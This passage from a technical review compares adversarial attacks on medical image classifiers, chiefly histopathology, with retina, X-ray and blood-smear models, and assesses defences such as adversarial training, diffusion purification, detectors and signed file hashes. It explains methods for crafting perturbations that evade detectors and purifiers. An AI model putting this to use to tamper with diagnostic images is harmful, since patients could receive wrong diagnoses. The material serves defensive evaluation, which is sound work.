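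They used the same attacks (FGSM and 20-step PGD), perturbation limits and convolutional architectures (Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121) for each kind of image. The table gives the AUROC at their main limit of 0.02 on the −1 to 1 scale, or 2.55 grey levels, averaged over both attacks and both architectures. "Same" and "different" indicate whether the surrogate and the target have the same architecture.

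| Starting weights of both models | Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Histopathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | different | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | none | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | same | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | different | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With random starting weights and a surrogate of the same architecture, the three kinds of image have similar AUROCs under attack, and histopathology's is the lowest. With ImageNet weights, histopathology's AUROC is by far the highest, while the attack completely reverses the retinal classifier's ranking of patients. Someone who tested only pretrained networks, as most medical imaging groups do, would conclude that H&E images are unusually robust.

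Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pretraining helped attacks transfer most on the datasets where it also improved accuracy most. It raised the AUROC by 0.08 for retinal images and 0.03 for X-rays, but did not improve it for histopathology. They suggest that networks that benefit from pretraining keep more of what they learned from ImageNet, and so share more weaknesses with each other. This would explain why pretraining did not help the attacker in histopathology, but not why it made the attack less effective there. Three datasets are also too few to establish the pattern.

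The reversal also disappeared when the target had less training data. Bortsova and colleagues trained the target on 14,892 patches, a tenth of the usual number, and the surrogate on patches from other patients. An attack from a surrogate with the same architecture lowered the target's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.73 with pretraining and from 0.81 to 0.78 without it. Neither result is very informative about products built on a pathology foundation model, since an attacker who has the same frozen network doesn't need a surrogate for that part.

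The three tasks still differed in dataset size, image size and number of labels. The histopathology models had 147,456 training and validation images, compared with about 39,000 for the retinal models and 44,000 for the X-ray models. The retinal images were 512 pixels wide, the X-rays 256 and the lymph node patches 96. The X-ray attack also had to increase a loss summed over 15 labels, which may be why the X-ray AUROC fell less than the other two when all the models started from random weights.

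They also shuffled each perturbation's pixels, the control that was missing from Wang and colleagues' universal attack. On histopathology images, the AUROC stayed at 0.87 even at the largest perturbation limit, about 7.7 grey levels. On retinal images, shuffled FGSM noise at that limit lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.73, so ordinary damage to the image explains part of the strongest attacks' apparent success there.

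Changes made with the same ε were not equally visible across image types. Judging by eye, the researchers found that changes limited to 2.55 grey levels were subtle but visible on X-rays, and almost imperceptible on retinal and H&E images. Comparing results at equal ε measures how sensitive the models are. To find which images are easiest to alter unnoticed, a study would have to match visibility instead, which would allow a larger ε for H&E images than for X-rays.

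The attacker's training data mattered more for histopathology than for retinal images or X-rays. When a surrogate with the target's architecture was trained on patches from different patients instead of the target's training data, the target's AUROC under attack rose from 0.41 to 0.67. The same change raised it from 0.44 to 0.56 for retinal images and from 0.48 to 0.56 for X-rays. A transfer test in which both models share training data will therefore overstate the danger to a tissue classifier trained on private slides.

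### The MedMNIST collection

MedMNIST is a collection of benchmarks that shrinks many kinds of medical image to the same small size. One of them, PathMNIST, contains the colorectal patches. *SORA* (2026) describes PathMNIST as 107,180 images of 28 × 28 pixels, with the 7,180 patches from separate patients as the test set. At that size, each pixel covers 4 µm of tissue, so a lymphocyte's nucleus is about two pixels wide. A network can still use colour and the coarse arrangement of the tissue, but almost none of the texture inside nuclei.

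*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) tested five MedMNIST datasets using the same convolutional network, the same 32-pixel image size, and AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255. Accuracy fell to about 0% for every undefended network. This confirms that the networks are fragile, but because all the accuracies are near zero, they can't show which kinds of image are more vulnerable.

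Adversarially trained versions of the networks stayed accurate enough for a comparison. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

| Set | Image | Classes | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | colorectal H&E | 9 | 76.08% | 57.45% | 76% |
| OctMNIST | cross-section of the retina | 4 | 72.60% | 59.00% | 81% |
| BreastMNIST | ultrasound | 2 | 74.75% | 64.79% | 87% |
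| PneumoniaMNIST | chest X-ray | 2 | 83.68% | 73.85% | 88% |
| OrganSMNIST | CT slice | 11 | 73.71% | 67.88% | 92% |

PathMNIST, the tissue set, lost the most accuracy. The number of classes can't fully explain this, because the CT set has more classes and lost the least. Colour may be a reason, since PathMNIST is the only colour set of the five and a colour image gives the attacker three values per pixel to change. The gap may therefore have little to do with tissue.

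Mouton and colleagues also repeated Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment on medical images. They trained a new network only on perturbed, mislabelled images. On unaltered PathMNIST patches from other patients, the network reached a balanced accuracy of 59.24%, compared with 88.55% after ordinary training and 11% from guessing. On chest X-rays, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% from guessing.

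This is the most direct evidence so far that perturbations of H&E images contain patterns that also occur in real tissue of the target class. However, the targets were random, so the same leak is possible here as in the first version of the original experiment. The result also may not hold for full-size patches.

*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* contradicts the ranking in the table. Its networks learned from only 50 images per class, and it averages results for 10-step PGD over perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255. The F1 score (out of 1) of the network that was most accurate on PathMNIST fell from 0.523 to 0.111 on that set and from 0.258 to 0.008 on the retinal cross-sections. The four networks kept 21% to 32% of their original scores on PathMNIST but only 3% to 18% on the retinal set, whereas Mouton and colleagues found slightly better retention on the retinal set than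 on the tissue set. The networks in the two studies differ in design, training data and defences, any of which could have reversed the order.

A much larger experiment provides almost no evidence about differences between kinds of image. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, ran 3,500 combinations of model, attack and limit on PathMNIST and on skin, eye and chest X-ray images. White-box attacks on vision transformers succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on every dataset. But the researchers used models trained on ImageNet without fine-tuning them on medical images. They also counted every image misclassified after the attack as a success, even if the model had misclassified it before the attack, which inflates the rates.

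When they varied the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 32/255, the success rate for transformers had almost no correlation with the size of the perturbation (0.01). They conclude that success rates are an inadequate measure of robustness. A simpler explanation for the weak correlation is that most predictions were already wrong before the attack.

### Retina, X-ray, skin and blood smears

Finlayson and colleagues' 2018 PGD attacks on retinal, chest X-ray and skin images succeeded both directly and by transfer, and in 2019 they repeated their warning about such attacks for medical readers. Ma and colleagues write in their introduction that accuracy fell from above 87% to almost 0% in a study by Paschali and colleagues. This looks like a mistake, because *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports losses of up to 25% in that study.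 The larger fall fits Finlayson and colleagues' experiments, and Ma and colleagues saw a similar one after collecting their data in the same way.

At 1/255, their PGD attack reduced accuracy from 91.03% to 0% on retinal images, from 93.99% to 0% on chest X-rays and from 87.62% to 0.43% on skin images. The X-ray classifier was weak even before the attack, with an AUROC of only 0.61. It probably reached 94% accuracy by predicting "no finding" for most patients.

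The classifier's design can matter more than the kind of image. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023), a review of attacks on eye images, describes a 2018 study by Shah and colleagues in which perturbed retinal photographs made with one convolutional network lowered a second network's accuracy by 45%. The same photographs lowered the accuracy of a system that looks for known types of lesion by 0.6%. The comparison favours the lesion system, because the attacker computed the perturbations on a network much more like the other target.

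Hirano and colleagues (2021) studied universal perturbations for medical images. According to Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, they found that a single small pattern can make networks fail on most image classification tasks and is hard to spot because it barely changes the statistics of the data. By contrast, Budathoki and Dhakal (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, searched for a universal perturbation and did not find one. Their models outline structures in radiology, endoscopy and photographic images instead of choosing a class, and PGD made the outlines significantly worse. The failed search doesn't prove that no such pattern exists, and changing one label per image is easier than spoiling a whole outline.

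Blood smears are the images most similar to H&E images here, since they also show stained cells under a microscope. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested malaria detectors on a balanced set of 27,558 cell images. They asked whether storing a network's weights as 8-bit integers, which lets it run on a phone, also protects it from adversarial attacks.

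After one FGSM step, an 8-bit transformer kept 68% accuracy and its full-precision version 15%, which suggested that lower precision protects the model. But 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03 (7.7 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced both the 8-bit transformer and a small convolutional network to 0%. The 8-bit transformer kept 81% when the researchers attacked it with perturbations made on the convolutional network. Testing with only FGSM or only the transfer attack would have made the detector look fairly robust.

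Hasan and colleagues also cite a lung CT classifier, tested by Yinusa and Faezipour, that fell from 98.91% to 4.00% under PGD. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that medical vision-language models that answer questions about images, when given ordinary fine-tuning, dropped to an overall accuracy of 25% to 26% under attack across several kinds of image. If the questions offer four answers, guessing would score about the same, so the attack may have destroyed the useful information without steering the models to wrong answers.

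### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

Ma and colleagues claim that medical image classifiers are easier to attack than natural image classifiers. Their comparison of perturbation sizes, 1/255 for medical images and 8/255 for natural images, doesn't establish this because it mixes untargeted and targeted attacks. Bortsova and colleagues also object that the claim applies only to white-box attacks. In their transfer tests, perturbations became visible before they were highly effective, which suggests that medical systems may not be very easy to attack in practice.

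H&E classifiers are fragile in white-box tests. Foote and colleagues needed perturbations of no more than half a grey level, and in another study foundation models lost much of their performance at about a tenth of a grey level. But neither study ran the same attack on photographs. The missing experiment is to fine-tune the same network on two tissue classes and on two classes of photograph, with equal numbers of images, and find the smallest successful ε for each image.

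Ma and colleagues propose two causes for the difference they report, and both can be checked against what is known about tissue.

On some medical images, the gradient was large over much wider areas than on photographs. Ma and colleagues suggest that rich biological texture makes the network respond to areas unrelated to the diagnosis, so small changes there affect its output. They call this only a partial explanation because some photographs also have complex textures.

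The idea fits a skin image with one mole better than an H&E patch. In a patch of tumour or smooth muscle, tissue often fills the frame and its texture is part of the diagnosis, so there may be no irrelevant region for the attack to exploit. Wang and colleagues' results even suggest the opposite, since smooth muscle, which has a dense texture, best resisted their universal pattern. The lymph node patches in Bortsova and colleagues' study are an exception, because their label depends only on whether the centre contains tumour. Limiting PGD to the surrounding border would test the idea on real tissue.

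Ma and colleagues consider the use of networks larger than the task needs to be the main cause of medical images' vulnerability. In the middle layers of ResNet-50, medical images produced simpler patterns than photographs did, and their loss rose much more sharply as the perturbation grew. They infer that a large network trained on a simple task becomes oversensitive. However, they used ResNet-50 for every medical dataset, so they did not test whether a smaller network would be less vulnerable.

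A steep loss is also weak evidence of vulnerability, because scaling up the logits makes the loss steeper without changing which perturbations succeed. Ma and colleagues trained their medical networks for 300 epochs, which may have produced large logits. A better measure of vulnerability would be the gap between the logits divided by the size of that gap's gradient.

Results on H&E images give little support to model size as the main cause. Under the same PGD attack, DINOv2-B lost nearly twice as many F1 points as Phikon, a model of equal size. Reducing a network's size is evidently not enough to make it robust, since all four networks in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* have fewer than a million parameters and still lost more than two thirds of their score on PathMNIST.

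### Are attacked medical images easier to detect?

Ma and colleagues also found that attacked medical images were easy to detect. One of their detectors measures how densely the training images of the predicted class surround a new image in the network's output. It separated attacked from normal images with an AUROC above 0.99 for every attack and all three kinds of image. Another detector, trained on the features of a late layer, scored above 0.98. They report that such detectors often score below 0.80 against some attacks on photographs.

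They explain this by how the attack shifts the network's attention. On a photograph of a cat, attention might shift from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. On a medical image, it shifted from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which produced features unlike those of any normal image.

This explanation is less convincing for a patch full of tumour, where attention can only move to more tumour. Foote and colleagues found attacked tumour patches close to real non-tumour patches on their feature map, so a distance-based detector might miss them. Wang and colleagues' universal pattern pushed the features of all nine classes into one tight cluster, which should be much easier to detect. How well a detector works on H&E images may therefore depend mainly on the attack.

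Ma and colleagues tested only attacks that were not designed to avoid detection. They acknowledge that future attacks could produce features indistinguishable from normal ones, and Bortsova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about a detector can often evade it.

### The results side by side

The last column of the table shows which results can be compared. Grey levels are calculated on the assumption that ε applies to the pixel scale each study describes.

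| Image | Model | Attack and limit | Before → after | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H&E, lymph node | two convolutional networks, random start | transfer, 2.55 grey levels | AUROC 0.87 → 0.41 | Bortsova and colleagues: good with retina and X-ray below, but image size and training data differ |
| Retina | same | same | AUROC 0.86 → 0.44 | as above |
| Chest X-ray | same | same | AUROC 0.75 → 0.48 | as above, but with 15 labels |
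| H&E, colorectal, 32 pixels | adversarially trained convolutional network | AutoAttack, 4 grey levels | 76.1% → 57.5% | Mouton and colleagues: fair with their other four sets, but only this one is in colour |
| Retina | ResNet-50 | PGD, 1 grey level or 0.5 | 91.0% → 0.0% | Ma and colleagues: same network and attack for X-ray and skin, but all results are near zero |
| Chest X-ray | same | same | 94.0% → 0.0% | as above |
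| Skin | same | same | 87.6% → 0.4% | as above |
| Blood smear, malaria | 8-bit transformer | PGD, 7.7 grey levels | 97.9% → 0.0% | Hasan and colleagues: none, single kind of image |
| Lung CT | convolutional network | PGD | 98.9% → 4.0% | none, second-hand figure |

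## Choosing a defence and testing it

Adversarial training is the best-supported defence for tissue classifiers. It makes small perturbations much less effective, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered patches and may not protect against perturbations larger than those used in training. A developer can add a filter, purifier or detector to a finished classifier without retraining it, but most of the good results for these add-ons come from tests using attacks that were not adapted to them.

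### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the original patches. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each patch that PGD can find within the limit:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every i

Here θ is the network's parameters and E is the average over the training patches. For each batch, the training algorithm runs PGD with the parameters fixed, then updates them to lower the loss on the perturbed patches. It has to compute new perturbations each time because the old ones lose their effect as the network changes. With five PGD steps, each update takes about six gradient computations instead of one.

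The linear model from earlier shows what this does to the weights. With the two classes labelled y = ±1, adversarial training minimises the loss of a score already reduced by the worst perturbation:

y · s(x) − ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The model now has to keep its weights small as well as separate the classes. It may therefore stop using a faint texture that predicts the label but is easily disrupted. Losing that texture lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered patches.

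Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained a ResNet on images perturbed by PGD at ε = 0.0015 and trained their vision transformer adversarially. The table gives the patient-level AUROC without and with adversarial training.

| ε of the attack | Kidney, ResNet | Kidney, transformer | Stomach, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 0.960 → 0.954 | 0.958 → 0.938 | 0.782 → 0.754 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 → 0.951 | 0.944 → 0.932 | 0.380 → 0.731 |
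| 0.00075 | 0.749 → 0.944 | 0.908 → 0.922 | 0.029 → 0.679 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 → 0.932 | 0.827 → 0.906 | 0.000 → 0.595 |

On kidney cancer, the training barely reduced the ResNet's performance on unaltered slides and restored nearly all of its performance under attack. It helped the transformer less and made it worse against the weakest attack. When both networks had the training, the ResNet scored higher at every attack strength, which weakens the case for choosing a transformer for its robustness. On stomach cancer, the trained transformer scored higher than the trained ResNet against the strongest attack (0.657 against 0.595), though neither score is good enough for a diagnosis.

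They also tried dual batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and spread, and the dual version keeps separate statistics for unaltered and attacked images. With this method, the ResNet did no better under attack than with plain adversarial training, and its AUROC on unaltered kidney slides was 0.946. A hospital would also have to choose one set of statistics without knowing whether someone had altered the image.

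According to the abstract, both methods "require precise knowledge of the type of attack", but the success rates on individual tiles suggest a narrower requirement. A ResNet trained only on PGD images also resisted FGSM, FAB, Square Attack and AutoAttack at the three small limits. AutoAttack's success at ε = 0.0015, for example, fell from 48.67% to 6.89%. The training did not protect against attacks with a much larger limit or attacks that change the image in a different way. At ε = 0.1, AutoAttack succeeded on 62.00% of tiles, compared with 54.89% before the training. AdvDrop, which removes fine detail, succeeded on 68.89% at its first setting, almost exactly as before, and its success at its third setting rose from 55.78% to 75.78%.

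If the number of correctly classified tiles caps the success rate, the rate may have risen at ε = 0.1 simply because the trained ResNet classified 279 tiles correctly before the attack, instead of 247. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the training made the network weaker.

The gap between the tested limits is a bigger concern. On the 0 to 1 scale, a change of 0.0015 is less than half a grey level, so rounding usually removes it when the patch is saved. The next limit tested is 67 times larger. The limits that matter for stored images, 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, all lie between these two. A developer who copies the training recipe at ε = 0.0015 therefore has no evidence that it protects stored files.

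### The cost at larger limits

Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology*, used a limit of 8/255. Their method, HSAT, learns features without class labels by training the network to give similar features to two modified copies of a patch, to patches from the same slide and to patches from the same patient. In each round of training, PGD takes five steps to alter the patches so that these features become less similar, and the parameter update then makes them more similar. To classify a new patch, the system compares its features with those of the nearest training patches.

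They tested it on OpenSRH, a collection of brain tumour images from 303 patients. These are stimulated Raman images, taken of unstained tissue with a laser microscope, so the results may not carry over to H&E images. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. The ordinary version learned the same three levels of similarity without attacked images, and the patch-only version used adversarial training only on pairs of modified copies.

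| | Ordinary | Patch-only adversarial | HSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, no attack | 83.10% | 44.84% | 66.43% |
| Patches, PGD at 8/255 | 5.52% | 44.23% | 57.18% |
| Slides, no attack | 89.11% | 58.37% | 76.26% |
| Slides, PGD at 8/255 | 3.11% | 56.81% | 75.10% |

HSAT mislabels about a third of unaltered patches, twice as many as the ordinary network. If all errors count equally, it gives more correct labels overall only when an attacker alters more than about 24% of the patches. Most laboratories would expect far fewer altered patches. HSAT could still be worthwhile if errors caused by an attacker would do much more harm than ordinary ones, or if a second, more accurate model handles routine cases.

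The robust accuracy of 57.18% probably overestimates worst-case accuracy. The test attack ran for ten steps and pushed each patch's features away from their original values without aiming for a wrong label. At 4/255, the HSAT network classified 47 of the 60 test patients correctly under attack and 46 without it. The one-patient difference could be chance, but the result suggests that the attack often moved the features in harmless directions. A stronger test would push each patch towards training patches of other classes, since the training patches' labels decide the prediction.

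Perturbations made on other networks at 8/255 lowered HSAT's patch accuracy by 2.33 points on average, compared with 31.71 points for the ordinary ResNet-50.

There is less evidence for H&E images when perturbations are large enough to survive saving the image. Mouton and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept about three quarters of its accuracy on small colorectal patches under AutoAttack, but the defence appears to have lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about 12 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

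Adversarial training can also fail. Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar (2023), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, tried it with seven network designs on H&E patches of lymph nodes, at a perturbation limit of 2/255. Six did no better than chance. The seventh, GoogLeNet, reached 70% accuracy on unaltered patches and 57% on attacked ones.

They suggest that the task is the cause, because a single tumour pixel in the central 32 × 32 pixels makes a patch positive. This confuses the area of a change with its magnitude. A few tumour cells cover little of the patch, but they can change its pixels by far more than 2 grey levels, so a robust network could in principle detect them. The training settings may also be a cause, because the networks were sensitive to them and tended to collapse when training ran too long.

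### Why the attacker must know about the defence

A developer fixes the defence before releasing a product, and an attacker can choose a method afterwards. If a test uses perturbations made for the undefended classifier, it shows only whether those particular perturbations still work. An adaptive attack treats the defence as part of the model. For a step D that processes the patch before classification, the attacker solves

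maximise E_r[L(f(D_r(x + δ)), y)], subject to the usual limit on δ

where r stands for any random choices that D makes. Keeping the design secret doesn't remove the need for this test, because a manual, a former employee or a published article may reveal it. For an adversarially trained network, ordinary PGD is already adaptive, since the defence is in the parameters that PGD reads.

Wang and colleagues tested a blurring filter that largely protected seven pathology foundation models from the original universal perturbation, but not from one optimised through the filter. The second perturbation lowered accuracy on UNI2-h and on the six other models, which the attacker could not access.

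The filter blurs images even when nobody attacks. Wang and colleagues tested three strengths, expressed as the numerical aperture of an equivalent lens: 0.123, 0.0491 and 0.0246. In green light, the finest visible pattern would repeat every 2.2, 5.6 or 11.2 µm, respectively. The strongest filter would therefore blur whole lymphocyte nuclei into their surroundings. They call the loss of image quality clinically unacceptable. That objection applies to the images pathologists view, and a laboratory could filter only the copy that goes to the classifier. The adaptive attack is a more serious problem than this loss of quality.

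They also tested robustness tokens, a few extra learned vectors that a vision transformer processes alongside the image's vectors. The tokens hardly changed accuracy on unaltered patches. Under attack, the tokens raised UNI2-h's accuracy only from 12.3% to 14.4%, and they lowered Virchow's from 24.5% to 19.9% and Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 9.96%.

Wang and colleagues made the perturbation on UNI2-h without its tokens, so an attacker who knew about the defence could do at least as well. They suggest that the additional parameters may introduce new weaknesses, but the experiment doesn't test this. The article doesn't give the perturbation limit used to train the tokens. If it was far below the attack's 20 grey levels, the tokens may have had little chance of stopping the attack.

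They also propose to "vaccinate" models by training on universal perturbations, but they report no test of this. If training used only one fixed perturbation, the network could learn to ignore it and remain vulnerable to others. The min-max objective avoids this by computing new perturbations throughout training.

### Purifying the patch with a diffusion model

Diffusion models are image generators that learn to remove noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) uses them as a defence called DiffPure. The software first mixes random noise z into the patch,

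noisy patch = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · z, with a between 0 and 1

and the diffusion model then reconstructs a clean image for the classifier. A smaller a adds more noise. There has to be enough to drown the perturbation, but too much also destroys the structures that determine the label.

Ankile and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 lymph node patches, with PGD limited to 2 grey levels. They trained the diffusion model on about 30,000 tissue images and used 40 denoising steps.

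| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| none (ResNet) | 87% | 6% |
| random noise only | 66% | 58% |
| adversarial training (GoogLeNet) | 70% | 57% |
| noise, then diffusion model | close to 87% | 75% |

Random noise alone disrupted the attack but also damaged the patch, so the diffusion model's contribution was to restore the tissue well enough to be classified. The 88% in the abstract is roughly the share of the original accuracy that the defence preserved under attack, not the accuracy itself.

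It is unclear whether the 75% would hold against an attacker who knows the defence. Ankile and colleagues call their attacks adaptive and say the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. But their formula maximises the loss of a single model h(x + δ) and does not show whether h includes the purifier. If h includes only the classifier, the table compares an adversarially trained network under a direct attack with a purifier that the attack did not account for.

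They also expect the purifier's randomness to make reliable attacks harder to design. As with random crops, an attacker can get round this by averaging gradients, which takes more computation. Testing purification is demanding enough that *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) is devoted to how researchers should do it. Before relying on purification for tissue images, a laboratory would need PGD results with gradients computed through all the denoising steps.

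Purification may also change how the tissue looks in the image. In the example from Ankile and colleagues, the reconstructed patch lost some of the original's details. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) warns that any processing before classification is riskier for medical images than for photographs, because the decisive region may cover only a few pixels. A purifier trained mostly on common tissue could smooth away a rare cell or replace it with something more typical. Comparing clean accuracy before and after purification, separately for small tumours and rare classes, would reveal this.

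Speed is another obstacle. At 40 steps per patch, a whole-slide image with 10,000 patches needs 400,000 passes through the diffusion model. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists two main weaknesses of existing purifiers: slowness and poor protection against attacks that don't limit the change to each pixel.

### Detecting altered patches

A detector sorts incoming patches into clean and attacked without changing the classifier. Wang and colleagues trained two, with 0.69 million and 17.42 million parameters. The smaller flagged 99.66% of attacked patches and passed 98.69% of clean ones, and the larger flagged 99.78% and passed 99.52%.

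Although these rates look excellent for single patches, they would produce many false positives on a slide, which contains thousands. Out of 10,000 clean patches, the smaller detector would flag about 131 and the larger about 48. A sensible rule would therefore raise an alarm only when the detector flags an unusually large share of a slide's patches. This should work against a universal perturbation added to every patch, since the detector would flag nearly all of them. It would miss the attack in *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, which alters a single patch, because one more flag would not stand out from the false positives.

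A more basic limitation is that Wang and colleagues trained the detectors to recognise the kind of fixed perturbation that their own method produces. The article doesn't report results for perturbations from a different method, or for ones designed to avoid detection. A network could reach these rates by memorising a few patterns. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, a study of cancer images, has a similar limitation. Its five detectors were trained on adversarial versions of the training images and tested on adversarial versions of the test images, but testing on new images alone doesn't show whether a detector can recognise a new attack.

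An adaptive test adds the detector to the attacker's loss. If d(x) is the detector's estimated probability that x is an attacked patch, an attacker who wants to disrupt a foundation model's features can

minimise cos(φ(x), φ(x + δ)) + λ · d(x + δ)

The number λ sets how much weight the attack gives to escaping detection. The tester should try several values of λ and count an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabels the patch and the detector does not flag it. Separate rates for misclassification and evasion would not show whether the same patches achieve both.

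*Medical Aegis* (2021) includes a test of this kind. Its defence combines a component that makes a network's features harder to manipulate with a detector for traces of an attack, especially in the early layers. *Medical Aegis* reports high accuracy on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, even against its strongest adaptive attack. Someone would have to repeat the test on H&E patches before a laboratory could rely on the defence.

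### Safeguards in the laboratory

A laboratory can also make it harder to alter an image. Wang and colleagues list the points at which someone could do so, including the glass slide and coverslip, the scanner, the image archive, the transfer between systems, and the web portal through which a remote patient or hospital uploads a slide for a second opinion.

File integrity checks protect the stages after scanning. Software calculates a hash, a short code that depends on every byte of the file, so changing a single pixel value changes it. An attacker who can replace the file could also replace a hash stored next to it. The scanner should therefore sign the hash with a secret key, and the classifier's software should verify the signature immediately before it cuts the slide into patches. This check stops even perturbations that no person or detector could notice, however the attacker made them.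 Legitimate recompression would also make verification fail, so the laboratory has to keep the original file.

Rescanning the glass slide produces a new image without any changes made to the old file. The pixels of two scans never match exactly, so the laboratory should compare the classifier's predictions on the two images rather than the pixels. It also needs to know how often predictions differ between two unaltered scans of the same slide.

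Wang and colleagues propose scanning the slide again to locate the attack. If a detector flags the stored image but not the new scan, the problem is probably in the digital systems. If it flags both, the laboratory scans a reference slide known to be clean. An alarm on this scan suggests a problem with the scanner, while the absence of an alarm suggests a problem with the patient's slide. The procedure begins only when the detector flags an image, so it cannot locate an attack that the detector misses.

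| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed hash | changes to the file in storage or transfer | a tampered slide or scanner, and changes made after verification |
| Rescanning | changes to the stored file | a tampered slide, or a scanner that alters every image |
| Clean reference slide | a scanner that alters every image | a tampered patient slide |
| Independent reading by a pathologist | wrong labels that the tissue contradicts | predictions that nobody can check by eye |

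The pathologist should record a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's answer, since a confident wrong label could influence the reading. For predictions such as response to therapy, the laboratory has to rely on the other safeguards.

### What regulators ask

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate, but sets no perturbation limit or minimum robust accuracy. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. They will cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

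The exact duties could still change. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* explains that some of the Act's requirements will not apply where the rules for medical devices and laboratory diagnostics already offer equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out the details.

In its guidance on medical device cybersecurity, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model and security test results. A threat model describes who might attack the device, by what route and with what access. A PGD result fits in such a submission if the access it assumes matches a route in the threat model.

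### What a robustness report should contain

"Robust" can mean stable under differences in scanners and staining, or resistant to adversarial attacks such as PGD. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised the average robustness index of ten foundation models from 0.72 to 0.87, but the index measures only the first kind. A report should give the two kinds of robustness under separate headings.

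| Part of the report | What to state |
|---|---|
| System | model version, defence, and every step from the stored file to the label |
| Attacker | knowledge of the parameters, the defence and the true diagnosis, and the point at which the change enters |
| Limit | norm and size in grey levels, with results at several sizes |
| Attack | loss, step size, number of steps and random starts, and whether gradients pass through the defence |
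| Checks | a gradient-free attack, random noise of the same size, and a run with more steps |
| Saved images | success after saving and reloading in the laboratory's own format |
| Baseline | accuracy on unaltered patches with and without the defence |
| Success | the images counted, with results for each pair of true and target class |
| Detector | false alarms per slide, and attacks that both fool the classifier and pass as clean |
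| Whole slides | the share of patches altered and the effect on the final diagnosis |
| Visibility | the observers, the question they answered and the measured change in the images |

The report also needs a margin of error. Patches from one patient resemble each other, so 1,000 patches from 50 patients carry less information than 1,000 patches from 1,000 patients. To allow for this, the tester can repeatedly draw patients at random with replacement, recalculate the result each time and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

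An invented example shows how much detail a single result needs. A classifier correctly labels 950 of 1,000 tumour patches from 50 patients. The tester runs targeted PGD towards normal mucosa with a limit of 4 grey levels, 100 steps and ten random starts, computing gradients through the stain normalisation and the filter. The tester then saves the attacked patches as 8-bit files and reloads them. The classifier labels 310 of the 950 reloaded patches as normal mucosa, 220 as another wrong class and 420 as tumour. The targeted success rate is 310 / 950, or 33%, and the accuracy under this attack is 420 / 1,000, or 42%.
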